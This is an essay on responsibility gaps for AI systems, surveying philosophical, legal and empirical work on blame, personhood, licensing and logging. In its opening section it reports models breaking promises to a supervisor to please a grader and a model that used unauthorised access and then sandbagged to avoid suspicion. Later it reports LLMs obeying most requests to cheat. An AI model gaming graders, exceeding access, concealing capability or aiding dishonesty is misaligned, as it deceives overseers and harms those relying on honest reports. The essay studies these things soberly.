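Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run in which an automated grader scored the model's work. A model may come to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. Watching it work won't reveal this, because the two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

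The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

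| Version of o3 | Copy that believes the grader rewards honesty | Copy that believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 24% | 40% |
| Late in the run | 9% | 87% |

The late version could keep a promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed that the grader favoured honesty. Its written reasoning often showed that it recognised the conflict too. But the promise itself seems to have had little effect on its behaviour, which apparently depended mainly on what it believed the grader favoured.

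This finding could count for or against the model's fitness to be held responsible. We would blame an employee who broke her word whenever her boss paid her to, because we assume she could have treated the promise as a reason to act differently. If the late version of o3 couldn't do that, it was closer to the man who can't help stealing, except that he wishes he could stop. The experiment measured only the model's behavior, so it can't show whether the model had this ability.

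These were also unfinished versions of an older model and had received no safety training. Released models have had that training and may behave much better. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also found that models sometimes recognise such experiments as tests. GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model acts on its moral judgments.

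### Knowledge and control

An AI agent that can search the web and read a firm's files often has better access to the facts than a clerk would, but it may still be poor at judging how reliable its answers are. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors partly to tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

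A model may also be wrong about its own situation. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes make mistakes about whether a grader is present. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's patient records because it believes it is in an exercise with invented patients. A human technician with good grounds for that belief would have an excuse, unless she could have found out the truth by opening one file. It makes sense to ask what evidence the agent could have checked too, although a model that has been through thousands of artificial exercises has more reason than the technician to suspect another one.

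The o3 experiment is fairly good evidence that a model's own intentions can make a difference to what it does, which is part of what List means by control. When the researchers changed what the model believed, its behavior changed too. But they had planted those beliefs, and OpenAI's training had shaped its goals. Some philosophers think a machine whose beliefs and goals originate this way can't be responsible, however capable it becomes.

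### Can a designed agent be responsible?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä noted that when critics argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, roboticists usually promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore granted robots all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, and argued that such robots might still not be responsible.

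They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is an equally talented colleague who, after years of reflection, has chosen a more varied life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. But Mele says only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's values came from manipulation.

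Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a great deal for itself, but it needs a goal, such as a score to maximise, before it can learn anything. Its engineers supply that goal and the robot can't get rid of it, so whatever it does in pursuit of the goal is not fully its own doing.

The natural reply is that people also get their first goals from genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of process matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But the brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, and a new robot has none to override. Mele does extend his account to an agent whom a devil creates with fixed values, and Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of the values needn't be an agent at all. Evolution might then count as such a source, and few people would accept the result that a mother who couldn't stop loving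 her children if she tried is not acting autonomously when she protects them.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, defends a similar argument by distinguishing two ways of controlling someone. If a schemer blocks all of a man's options except those that hurt a rival, the man can still be to blame if he wanted to hurt the rival anyway. He isn't to blame if the schemer instead plants that wish in his mind. Courtenage thinks design works in the second way, for companies as well as machines. In his view, companies can still be responsible because their human members can choose freely, while machines have no such members. He allows that a loose enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

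This exception makes the dispute one of degree. Gudmunsen (2025) goes further in *Designing responsible agents*, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, although an agent that meets the requirements of some theories would be much harder to build.

The objection is stronger as a reason to look at the designers. The late version of o3 was far more sensitive to the grader than the early one, and the model didn't choose the training that made it so. If a released model broke promises in the same way, the developer would have a lot to explain, but that wouldn't by itself excuse the model. A thief who teaches his son to steal is to blame for teaching him, but the son is also to blame once he is grown up and knows better.

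Courtenage also answers those who think only conscious beings can be responsible. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing and so can't understand what they do to people. Courtenage replies that young children are conscious but not responsible, and that people blame companies, which aren't conscious. The example of children shows only that consciousness isn't enough for responsibility. The example of companies won't persuade Sepinwall, who thinks it's a mistake to blame them, since they feel nothing either.

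### Can an optimiser respect a limit?

Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback can't be moral agents because of how they work. To respond to norms, Sarma says, something must treat certain limits as fixed rather than weigh them against benefits. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on would bring the best result.

Sarma says that training on human feedback rules out both, because it combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A model that refuses a dangerous request has only learned that refusing usually scores better, which is why people can find wordings that talk it out of refusing. Adding a separate filter to block bad answers doesn't help, because the limit then belongs to the filter and not to the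 model. Sarma concludes that no amount of further training could change this.

Sarma holds that the argument doesn't exclude humans, even though they pursue money and status. Sarma's reason is that evolution selected people for reproductive success, but they don't go through life calculating how to have the most descendants. They act on the mechanisms evolution left them with, and some of these let them stop pursuing money or status.

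This reply undermines Sarma's main argument, because much the same is true of a language model. During training, the score determines how the model's internal settings change. After training, the model produces text from those settings and need not be maximising any score. Training could have left it with something that works like a fixed limit, as evolution may have done for us. Whether it did is a question for experiments. The o3 results fit Sarma's picture of a machine that trades away its promises, but the early version did this much less than the late one, which suggests that the behaviour depends on the particular training.

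The standard may also be too strict. A doctor who breaks a lunch date to treat an injured cyclist has weighed a promise against something more important, but she is still a moral agent. Perhaps a moral agent must treat a few norms as absolute, but it can't treat every norm that way.

Sarma adds that the responsibility gap is a "mirage", since humans bear all the responsibility if a machine can't bear any. This doesn't follow. If the hospital's system can't be to blame for the woman's death, that is no reason to blame a board that took every reasonable care.

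### What exactly would we blame?

Suppose a firm's AI agent promises to pay a supplier on Friday, then holds the money back to improve the firm's monthly figures. Even someone who thinks machines can be responsible has to decide what to blame.

The underlying model is one candidate, but the same model may be working for thousands of other firms and keeping its promises there. The running copy that handled this invoice broke the promise, but it may have stopped running minutes later, leaving records but no agent to hold responsible for them.

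The third candidate is the whole product, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Leibo and colleagues choose something like this, because a long-running agent with a memory lasts long enough for other people to deal with it. The whole product is also the closest match to a company, which survives changes of staff. But its parts may come from several firms, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. The product that apologises to the supplier next week might then contain nothing involved in breaking the promise except a record of it.

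Sparrow objected that a machine can't suffer punishment. Courtenage answers that companies can't suffer either, yet courts still punish them. But a fine on a company hurts its owners and may worry its managers, who can then change how the company behaves. A fine on a software agent affects its conduct only if the agent has something to lose and takes that into account.

Leibo and colleagues suggest seizing an agent's funds, cutting off its access to networks, or withdrawing the registration it needs to do business. Such penalties could deter other agents, satisfy the victims, or remove or correct a faulty agent. Only deterring others and satisfying victims have much to do with punishment, since a car maker also removes and corrects faulty brakes without blaming them.

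Deterring an agent is difficult in practice because it could copy itself and obtain new credentials. Dishonest directors do something similar when they close a company that owes money and start a "phoenix company" in its place. Leibo and colleagues would therefore tie each agent to a lasting identity and record which agents it creates.

The late version of o3 adjusted its behavior to what it predicted the grader would reward, so the threat of a penalty might influence a model like that. But the model would then keep its promises because of the penalty, without having learned that breaking them is wrong. A company that treats fines as a cost of doing business behaves in much the same way.

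### A legal person without a conscience

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have this status, and lawmakers can grant it to things no one would blame. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize its importance to the local Māori. Maritime courts treat a ship as a defendant when they can't reach its owner, and can sell it to pay a claim. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, points out that law is a human construction, so it can treat an AI system as a legal agent whether or not the system is "really" one.

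In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money on someone else's behalf. He also argued that some rights could be justified on modest grounds, such as giving AI systems freedom of speech simply because people benefited from the information the systems produced.

List would give companies and AI systems legal rights only where this serves beings who matter for their own sake, such as humans and perhaps other animals. He suspects that no AI system matters in this way while its abilities remain limited, and he thinks that only something with at least the potential for consciousness can. An AI system without that potential could therefore deserve blame for what it does to us, even though we could not wrong it.

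The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters said this would merely put robots on a par with companies. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament said AI systems didn't need legal personality.

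Sharkey's worry is a version of the shell-company objection. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. A firm could give a risky trading agent its own legal personality and an almost empty bank account. If the agent ruined its customers, they could sue it but would recover almost nothing.

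List replies that making companies legal persons doesn't release directors and managers from responsibility for their part in what the companies do. Waltermann likewise thinks the law can hold both the AI and the people behind it responsible. They are right that legal personality needn't shield anyone. But company law usually does shield shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested, and a firm that lobbied for electronic persons would probably want the same protection.

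Leibo and colleagues make the most developed recent case for AI personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could have what they call "sanctionability without suffrage". They are most concerned about agents without owners, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If that program manipulates a market, a rule that makes owners answer for their software doesn't help, because there is no owner left. Leibo and colleagues would let courts act against the program itself, as they do against a ship.

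Legal personhood would give victims a defendant when nobody is behind the program. But a court can sell a ship because it is in the harbour, while a program can move to a server in another country. An owner who has hidden behind anonymous companies can also hide the program's money. Personhood would therefore help least when somebody has deliberately made the owner hard to find.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have declared AI systems non-sentient and barred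 them from owning property, running companies and marrying.

These laws concern legal status, so they leave open whether a machine could deserve blame. They also may not stop software from using a legal person's rights. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that a program makes every decision, and then leave the company with no human members. Many state laws would dissolve such a company within months, although Bayern thinks a well-drafted agreement could avoid this.

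## Does it matter if nobody is responsible?

If nobody deserves blame for the woman's death, her family may go without several things people expect after a serious wrong. They may want compensation, some assurance that other patients won't die the same way, someone to blame, and a reason to trust the hospital again. Some of these are much easier to provide than others when there is no culprit.

Compensation is the easiest part to arrange when nobody is responsible. The law could make someone pay without proof of fault, or a social insurance fund could pay, as Danaher (2016) suggests in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays people injured in accidents whether or not anyone was at fault.

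Safety also doesn't always depend on blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that a programmer who corrects a faulty system can prevent the next error, whether or not anyone was to blame for the last one. The hospital could freeze its ranking rule between reviews, and a regulator could make every hospital do the same. But somebody needs a reason to look for the fault and pay for the repair. *'Hard AI Crime'*, a 2024 article on offences by AI systems for which no person is guilty, warns that civil and administrative penalties may be too weak to give anyone that reason. If a trading agent earns its owner £5 million by breaking the rules, a £2 million fine still leaves the owner better off.

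Deserved blame is different because it has no substitute. Trust may also depend on it, if people expect serious harms to be punished.

### The retribution gap

Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want the culprit punished as severely as the wrong deserves. He cites experiments in which people gave up something of their own to punish those who broke a group's rules. In other experiments, people said they favoured deterrence but punished according to what they thought the offender deserved. As robots cause more harm, people will want more punishment. But the robots aren't fit for blame, and their makers may not deserve it either. Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap".

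He holds that a person deserves this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. There can therefore be a retribution gap even if an engineer was slightly careless and deserves some blame.

Danaher mainly fears that people will punish the wrong person. An angry public might turn on a programmer who had done her job well. Manufacturers might also design robots to attract the blame that they themselves deserve. And people who see serious harms go unpunished may lose respect for the law and retaliate on their own. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people reportedly threw rocks at other self-driving vehicles and slashed their tyres. This looked like retaliation, but the attackers may also have been afraid of the vehicles.

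Someone who believes in deserved punishment can reply that if nobody deserves to be punished, nobody is escaping justice. Danaher accepts this. The retribution gap is therefore not an injustice in itself, though it may lead to one if people insist on finding a culprit.

One could try to close the gap by announcing in advance that a company's senior managers will take the blame for its robots, as commanders do for their troops. But the person punished under such a rule may not deserve it. Danaher cites, as a warning, the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

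### Do careless people get away with it?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why such gaps are a problem and disputes the common answer that people will stop taking care if nobody can blame them. Königs argues that a gap can't arise where someone was careless or malicious, because that person is to blame. Careless people therefore still have reason to fear blame, claims for damages and punishment.

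He also answers Sparrow's claim that killing enemies is disrespectful when nobody is responsible for their deaths. A government can show respect in other ways, such as building a monument to the dead. The best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and autonomous weapons might help with that. If nobody wronged the dead, it is no objection that a monument doesn't acknowledge a wrong.

Königs is right about the blame careless people deserve, but their incentives depend on the blame they expect to face. They may escape blame if a complicated system makes carelessness hard to prove, or if the public blames the machine instead.

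### Should we welcome some gaps?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Suppose a doctor has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to help, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls this a tragic choice. She could pass the choice to a colleague, but then the colleague would suffer instead. Facebook's content moderators bear a similar burden when they look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so it could make the choice without anyone suffering for having made it, provided people don't blame whoever installed it.

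The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for the result. If managers let a machine divide a hospital's budget, they are as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be fully justified even when the choice has no right answer. He adds that people arguably shouldn't be held responsible for tragic choices, even those they make themselves.

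This last reply weakens Danaher's case for welcoming gaps. List defines a gap by comparing the machine with a human, so if the doctor doesn't deserve blame for choosing between her patients, there is no gap when a machine makes the same choice. Danaher has shown that machines could spare people guilt they don't deserve, but that benefit, though real, doesn't require a responsibility gap.

Nor does his argument apply to the woman in the hospital, because ranking her eleventh was a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

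Danaher also considers the worry that firms will use machines to disguise their own decisions, which critics call "agency laundering". Facebook, for example, pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after they helped advertisers target anti-Semitic users. Danaher answers that before an institution delegates a choice, it should openly discuss whether the choice is really tragic. But he also thinks it may sometimes be better if a system doesn't reveal how it weighs competing claims, because doing so returns the burden to people. Without that information, the hospital would find it hard to explain to a patient's daughter why her mother had to wait.

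A simpler reason to accept a gap is that avoiding it may lead to more deaths. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that the more a medical system outperforms doctors, the stronger the moral case for relying on it. If the hospital went back to letting doctors rank its patients, four more patients would die each year. Some bereaved families would have someone to blame, but that seems unlikely to be worth the additional deaths.

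### Is responsibility the wrong tool?

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs thinks the word "responsibility" is more confusing than helpful. Rigley (2022) summarises his argument in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*. Heinrichs would use more precise terms, such as accountability, liability and blameworthiness, and ask what each person has to justify. A data scientist may have to answer for a bias in the data without having to answer for everything the system did. Heinrichs believes that gaps seem to appear only when people ignore such differences.

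More precise questions would help the hospital's inquiry, but they wouldn't close the gap. After every person had justified her own part, the family could still ask whether anyone was to blame, and the answer could be no. Rigley also thinks Heinrichs is too quick to assume that AI systems' actions can never be their own.

### Whom do people blame?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested reactions to a story based on Sparrow's autonomous weapon example. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Each of the 307 participants from the United States, Japan and Germany was randomly assigned a version in which the pilot was either human or an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was and how responsible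 the pilot and the general were.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They considered the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, but rated it above the middle of the scale on average. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent a person, though still less responsible than the human pilot. The average responsibility rating for the pilot, human or AI, and the general together didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

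This supports Danaher's view that people want to blame someone. But when the pilot was an AI, some of the blame went to a machine that most philosophers consider unfit to be blamed. The general was the only person left to blame, and he received less blame than a human pilot would have. The participants' judgments therefore left a shortfall much like the one in List's definition.

The study used a single invented story, and only about fifty people in each country read each version, so it could have missed small differences. In some earlier studies people judged machines more leniently than humans, and in others they judged machines at least as harshly.

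How a machine looks and behaves can also affect how much people blame it. In a 2006 experiment that Danaher describes, people blamed a delivery robot more if it was more autonomous, and less if it explained what it was doing. In another, people held robots that looked less human less responsible. A manufacturer that wanted its robots to take the blame would therefore have a reason to make them look human and explain little.

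Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences but doubted that punishment would deter wrongdoing or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay damages. Making AI systems legal persons so that courts could punish them might therefore do little to satisfy the public.

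### Does delegating make people less honest?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they act through a machine. In the basic game, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

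In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. Those who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **A goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

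In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The table shows how many participants were honest. Its delegation figures for this study cover only those who chose to delegate.

| Who reported, and how | Honest in both studies, roughly | 95% confidence interval, compulsory delegation | 95% confidence interval, optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
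| Program, given rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program, given training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Program, given a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without telling the machine how to cheat, and so without seeing themselves as dishonest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter of the participants cheated even when they had to spell out each false report for the machine, compared with a twentieth of those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this difference.

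The dial may also exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the 15% figure. The main result held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial, so the effect is probably real.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die game, 390 people wrote instructions, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a second game, the agents declared people's income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

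Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they obeyed. Across the two games, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In the tax game, the models obeyed about 60%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's message. These models are old, so current ones may respond differently. But a person who delegates to a machine may lose the check that an employee reluctant to cheat would have provided.

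### Do people delegate to escape blame?

The experiments give only limited support to the fear that people will choose machines to avoid blame. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate if they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated under every method of instruction. In the later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

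*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, and dishonest people preferred dealing with the machine. But the paper's own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents can also make people more cooperative. Participants played a game in which group members had to pay enough into a common fund or risk losing their money.

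It is also unclear how well delegation protects people from blame. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people in charge could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But in Kneer and Christen's study, a general got more blame for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot.

Someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" because she hopes the machine will cheat is to blame if it does, so there is no responsibility gap. The same would be true of a hospital board that told its system to cut costs and deliberately avoided asking how. The danger is that people hide their responsibility from others or from themselves. Machines may make this harder in one way, since Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

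The die game can't show how people behave when they have more to lose. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating and had no colleagues, auditors or courts to worry about, so the game reveals more about how people protect their self-image than about how they avoid other people's blame. It also tests dishonesty, but carelessness is the greater danger to the hospital's patients. To find out whether machines make people careless, researchers would need to test whether a board checks a system less thoroughly when it expects the system to take the blame.

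## What would a fitness requirement demand of companies and AI systems?

List thinks society should deal with responsibility gaps before any harm occurs, by deciding who may operate. He proposes that regulators let powerful group agents, such as large companies, operate in high-stakes settings only if the way they are organised makes them fit to be held responsible for what they do. He proposes nearly the same rule for autonomous AI systems, except that the systems "or at least their legal representatives" must be fit to be held responsible.

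A machine that can't tell right from wrong may still operate if someone else takes responsibility for what it does. List offers this as a backup for cases where making the machine a moral agent is unrealistic but people still want to use it. Companies don't have this alternative. A ferry company that can't take in a warning and act on it should not run ferries, even if its directors promise to pay for any accidents.

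He sometimes calls the backup a transfer of responsibility and sometimes a transfer of liability, but an agreement can transfer only liability. A contract can make a company answer and pay for a death without making the company deserve blame.

### Five steps for a regulator

List doesn't write out a licensing procedure, but a regulator could turn his remarks into one:

1. Decide which settings are high-stakes. List leaves this to society, and suggests medicine, transport, finance and war as likely fields.
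2. Demand evidence that the applicant meets each condition of fitness: moral agency, knowledge and control.
3. Restrict what the applicant may do, depending on what is at stake.
4. Require enough assets, guarantees or insurance to pay fines and compensation.
5. If an AI system fails the second step, refuse permission unless its legal representatives accept a full transfer of liability and can pay.

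The first step is harder for general-purpose agents than for the systems List had in mind. The same agent might order potatoes for the hospital's canteen and insulin for its pharmacy. A regulator would have to license particular uses of the agent, because the stakes depend on the task.

List mentions restrictions only for organisations, but they would be at least as useful for machines. The regulator could forbid the hospital's system from changing its scoring rule between the board's monthly reviews. That restriction is easy to check, and it might have saved the woman with the headache.

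### The hospital applies for a licence

The hospital would need permission twice, once for itself and once for its ranking system. The regulator might find the following:

| Condition | The hospital | The ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The board can debate whether a ranking is fair and change it | It scores urgency but can't ask whether its order is fair |
| Knowledge | The board gets monthly results and can ask for more | It has the patients' notes but may give the wrong weight to what they contain |
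| Control | The board can suspend the system | It sets the order without anyone's approval |

The hospital would probably meet the requirement if its reviews reach people who can act on them. The system would fail on moral agency, so somebody else would have to be held responsible in its place. The developer doesn't see the patients, and the hospital can't easily inspect the software.

Suppose the hospital accepts the role and buys £10 million of insurance. When the woman dies, her family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The hospital must explain what happened and the insurer pays, but the inquiry still finds nobody to blame.

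The arrangement could still prevent some gaps. A hospital that has to pay for every wrong ranking has a reason to review the system weekly instead of monthly. It may also give a particular manager the duty to watch for dangerous rankings. If she then ignores one, she is to blame, whereas without that duty everyone might have assumed someone else was watching.

### Programming rules or training judgment

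To meet a fitness requirement in its own right, an AI system would need some capacity for moral judgment. According to List, engineers can build this capacity by writing moral rules into the software or by training it on examples of good decisions.

He imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve, damaging a parked car's mirror or mildly injuring its own passengers. Nobody could list every such situation in advance, so the car must be able to judge new ones. It might learn from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the right response, much as software learns to read chest X-rays from images paired with diagnoses.

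In the hospital, a written rule might require an immediate scan for anyone who takes blood thinners and has a sudden, violent headache. An inspector could check this with a few hundred invented patients. But the rule would miss a man with the same headache whose blood clots poorly because of liver disease. A system trained on 50,000 rankings by senior doctors might recognise the danger, but no inspector could say in advance which patients it would miss, and the system would also learn the doctors' bad habits.

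List concludes that there may be a trade-off between rules, which are easier to verify, and training, which may come closer to human moral judgment. A developer could soften the trade-off by using a few fixed rules for known dangers and trained judgment for everything else.

Some developers of language models now write down principles in ordinary language and train their models on them. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the principles for its general-access Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare rules and judgment much as List does. They generally prefer judgment but keep a few absolute prohibitions. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical. High-stakes settings fit that description, so even on their view a licensed system might need more rules than an ordinary chatbot.

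They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule blindly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

A regulator can use a published document of this kind as a standard for judging the model's behaviour. The document is not evidence that the model meets that standard, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always do so. The principles also don't fully fit some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so a regulator would have to find out which model a hospital's product contained.

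Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own ethical reasoning. An agent that puts oversight above ethics in this way can still be a moral agent. Askell and colleagues don't ask for blind obedience. They argue that a good person in Claude's position would accept this limit while nobody can yet verify an AI's values. Similarly, a junior surgeon who stops when her senior tells her to is still a moral agent, even if she thinks the senior is wrong.

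### Following the law

Obedience to the law may be easier to check than moral judgment. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, no matter who tells them to. People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, which they can't do for ethics.

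Language models can read statutes directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent could find the relevant law, reason about it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Legal scholars have tended to imagine instead that developers would translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the agents themselves without necessarily making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) compares this with Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

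In some high-stakes settings, such an agent would have to reach a minimum score in an evaluation before anyone could use it. O'Keefe and colleagues support this most strongly for government, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to restrain them. They are more cautious about private firms, where a badly designed approval system could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty.

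The evaluation would resemble List's demand for evidence, but it would test for less, because an agent can obey the law without making moral judgments. A device that keeps a lorry within the speed limit does this. The law also leaves many moral choices open, such as whether to scan an old man with chest pain before a young woman with a head injury. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that obeying the law is always enough, and they allow that agents may also need moral reasoning.

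### A flight recorder for machines

List also suggests equipping AI systems with an "ethical black box". In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. After an accident, investigators could use the record to work out what the robot did and why.

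*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard for a recorder that stores sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, each with a date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest ones.

The draft standard requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, but the reason for each decision is optional. A recorder could therefore comply without showing investigators why the robot acted as it did.

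How much data a recorder should keep depends on the system. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. The hospital's recorder would need to keep months of data, because the scoring rule might have started to go wrong long before the woman arrived.

Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes working models of a recorder for two small research robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a recorder in a staged accident with an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps the wearer lift things. Volunteers acted out the accident in a mock warehouse. Paul, who is wearing the suit, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul carries on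 alone, and a box falls on his face.

Two volunteer investigators, who didn't know the story, interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data. Every reading had dropped to zero at the moment of Paul's accident, so they could tell that the suit had lost power. They were much less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike, which was the question that mattered most for blame. The data showed no movement of the suit's arms during the argument, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing signals from Paul's muscles.

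For AI agents that work through software, the equivalent is a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool use, the results and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Investigators need such records because they often can't repeat what happened. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that providers change their models, so running the agent again may not reproduce what it did the first time.

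Recorded reasoning also needs careful reading, because an agent may write down a respectable reason for a decision that depended on something else, as people do in memos.

A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. People trust a flight recorder, by contrast, because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding evidence from secure hardware that the operator didn't build, which an independent party could check. This evidence would show that the right software kept the log, but not that the log contained everything that mattered.

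Recording everything also has drawbacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that extensive logs take up storage and can conflict with the duty to keep as little personal data as possible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. But it notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default. A regulator could reasonably bar a hospital from such an agreement unless the hospital kept its own logs.

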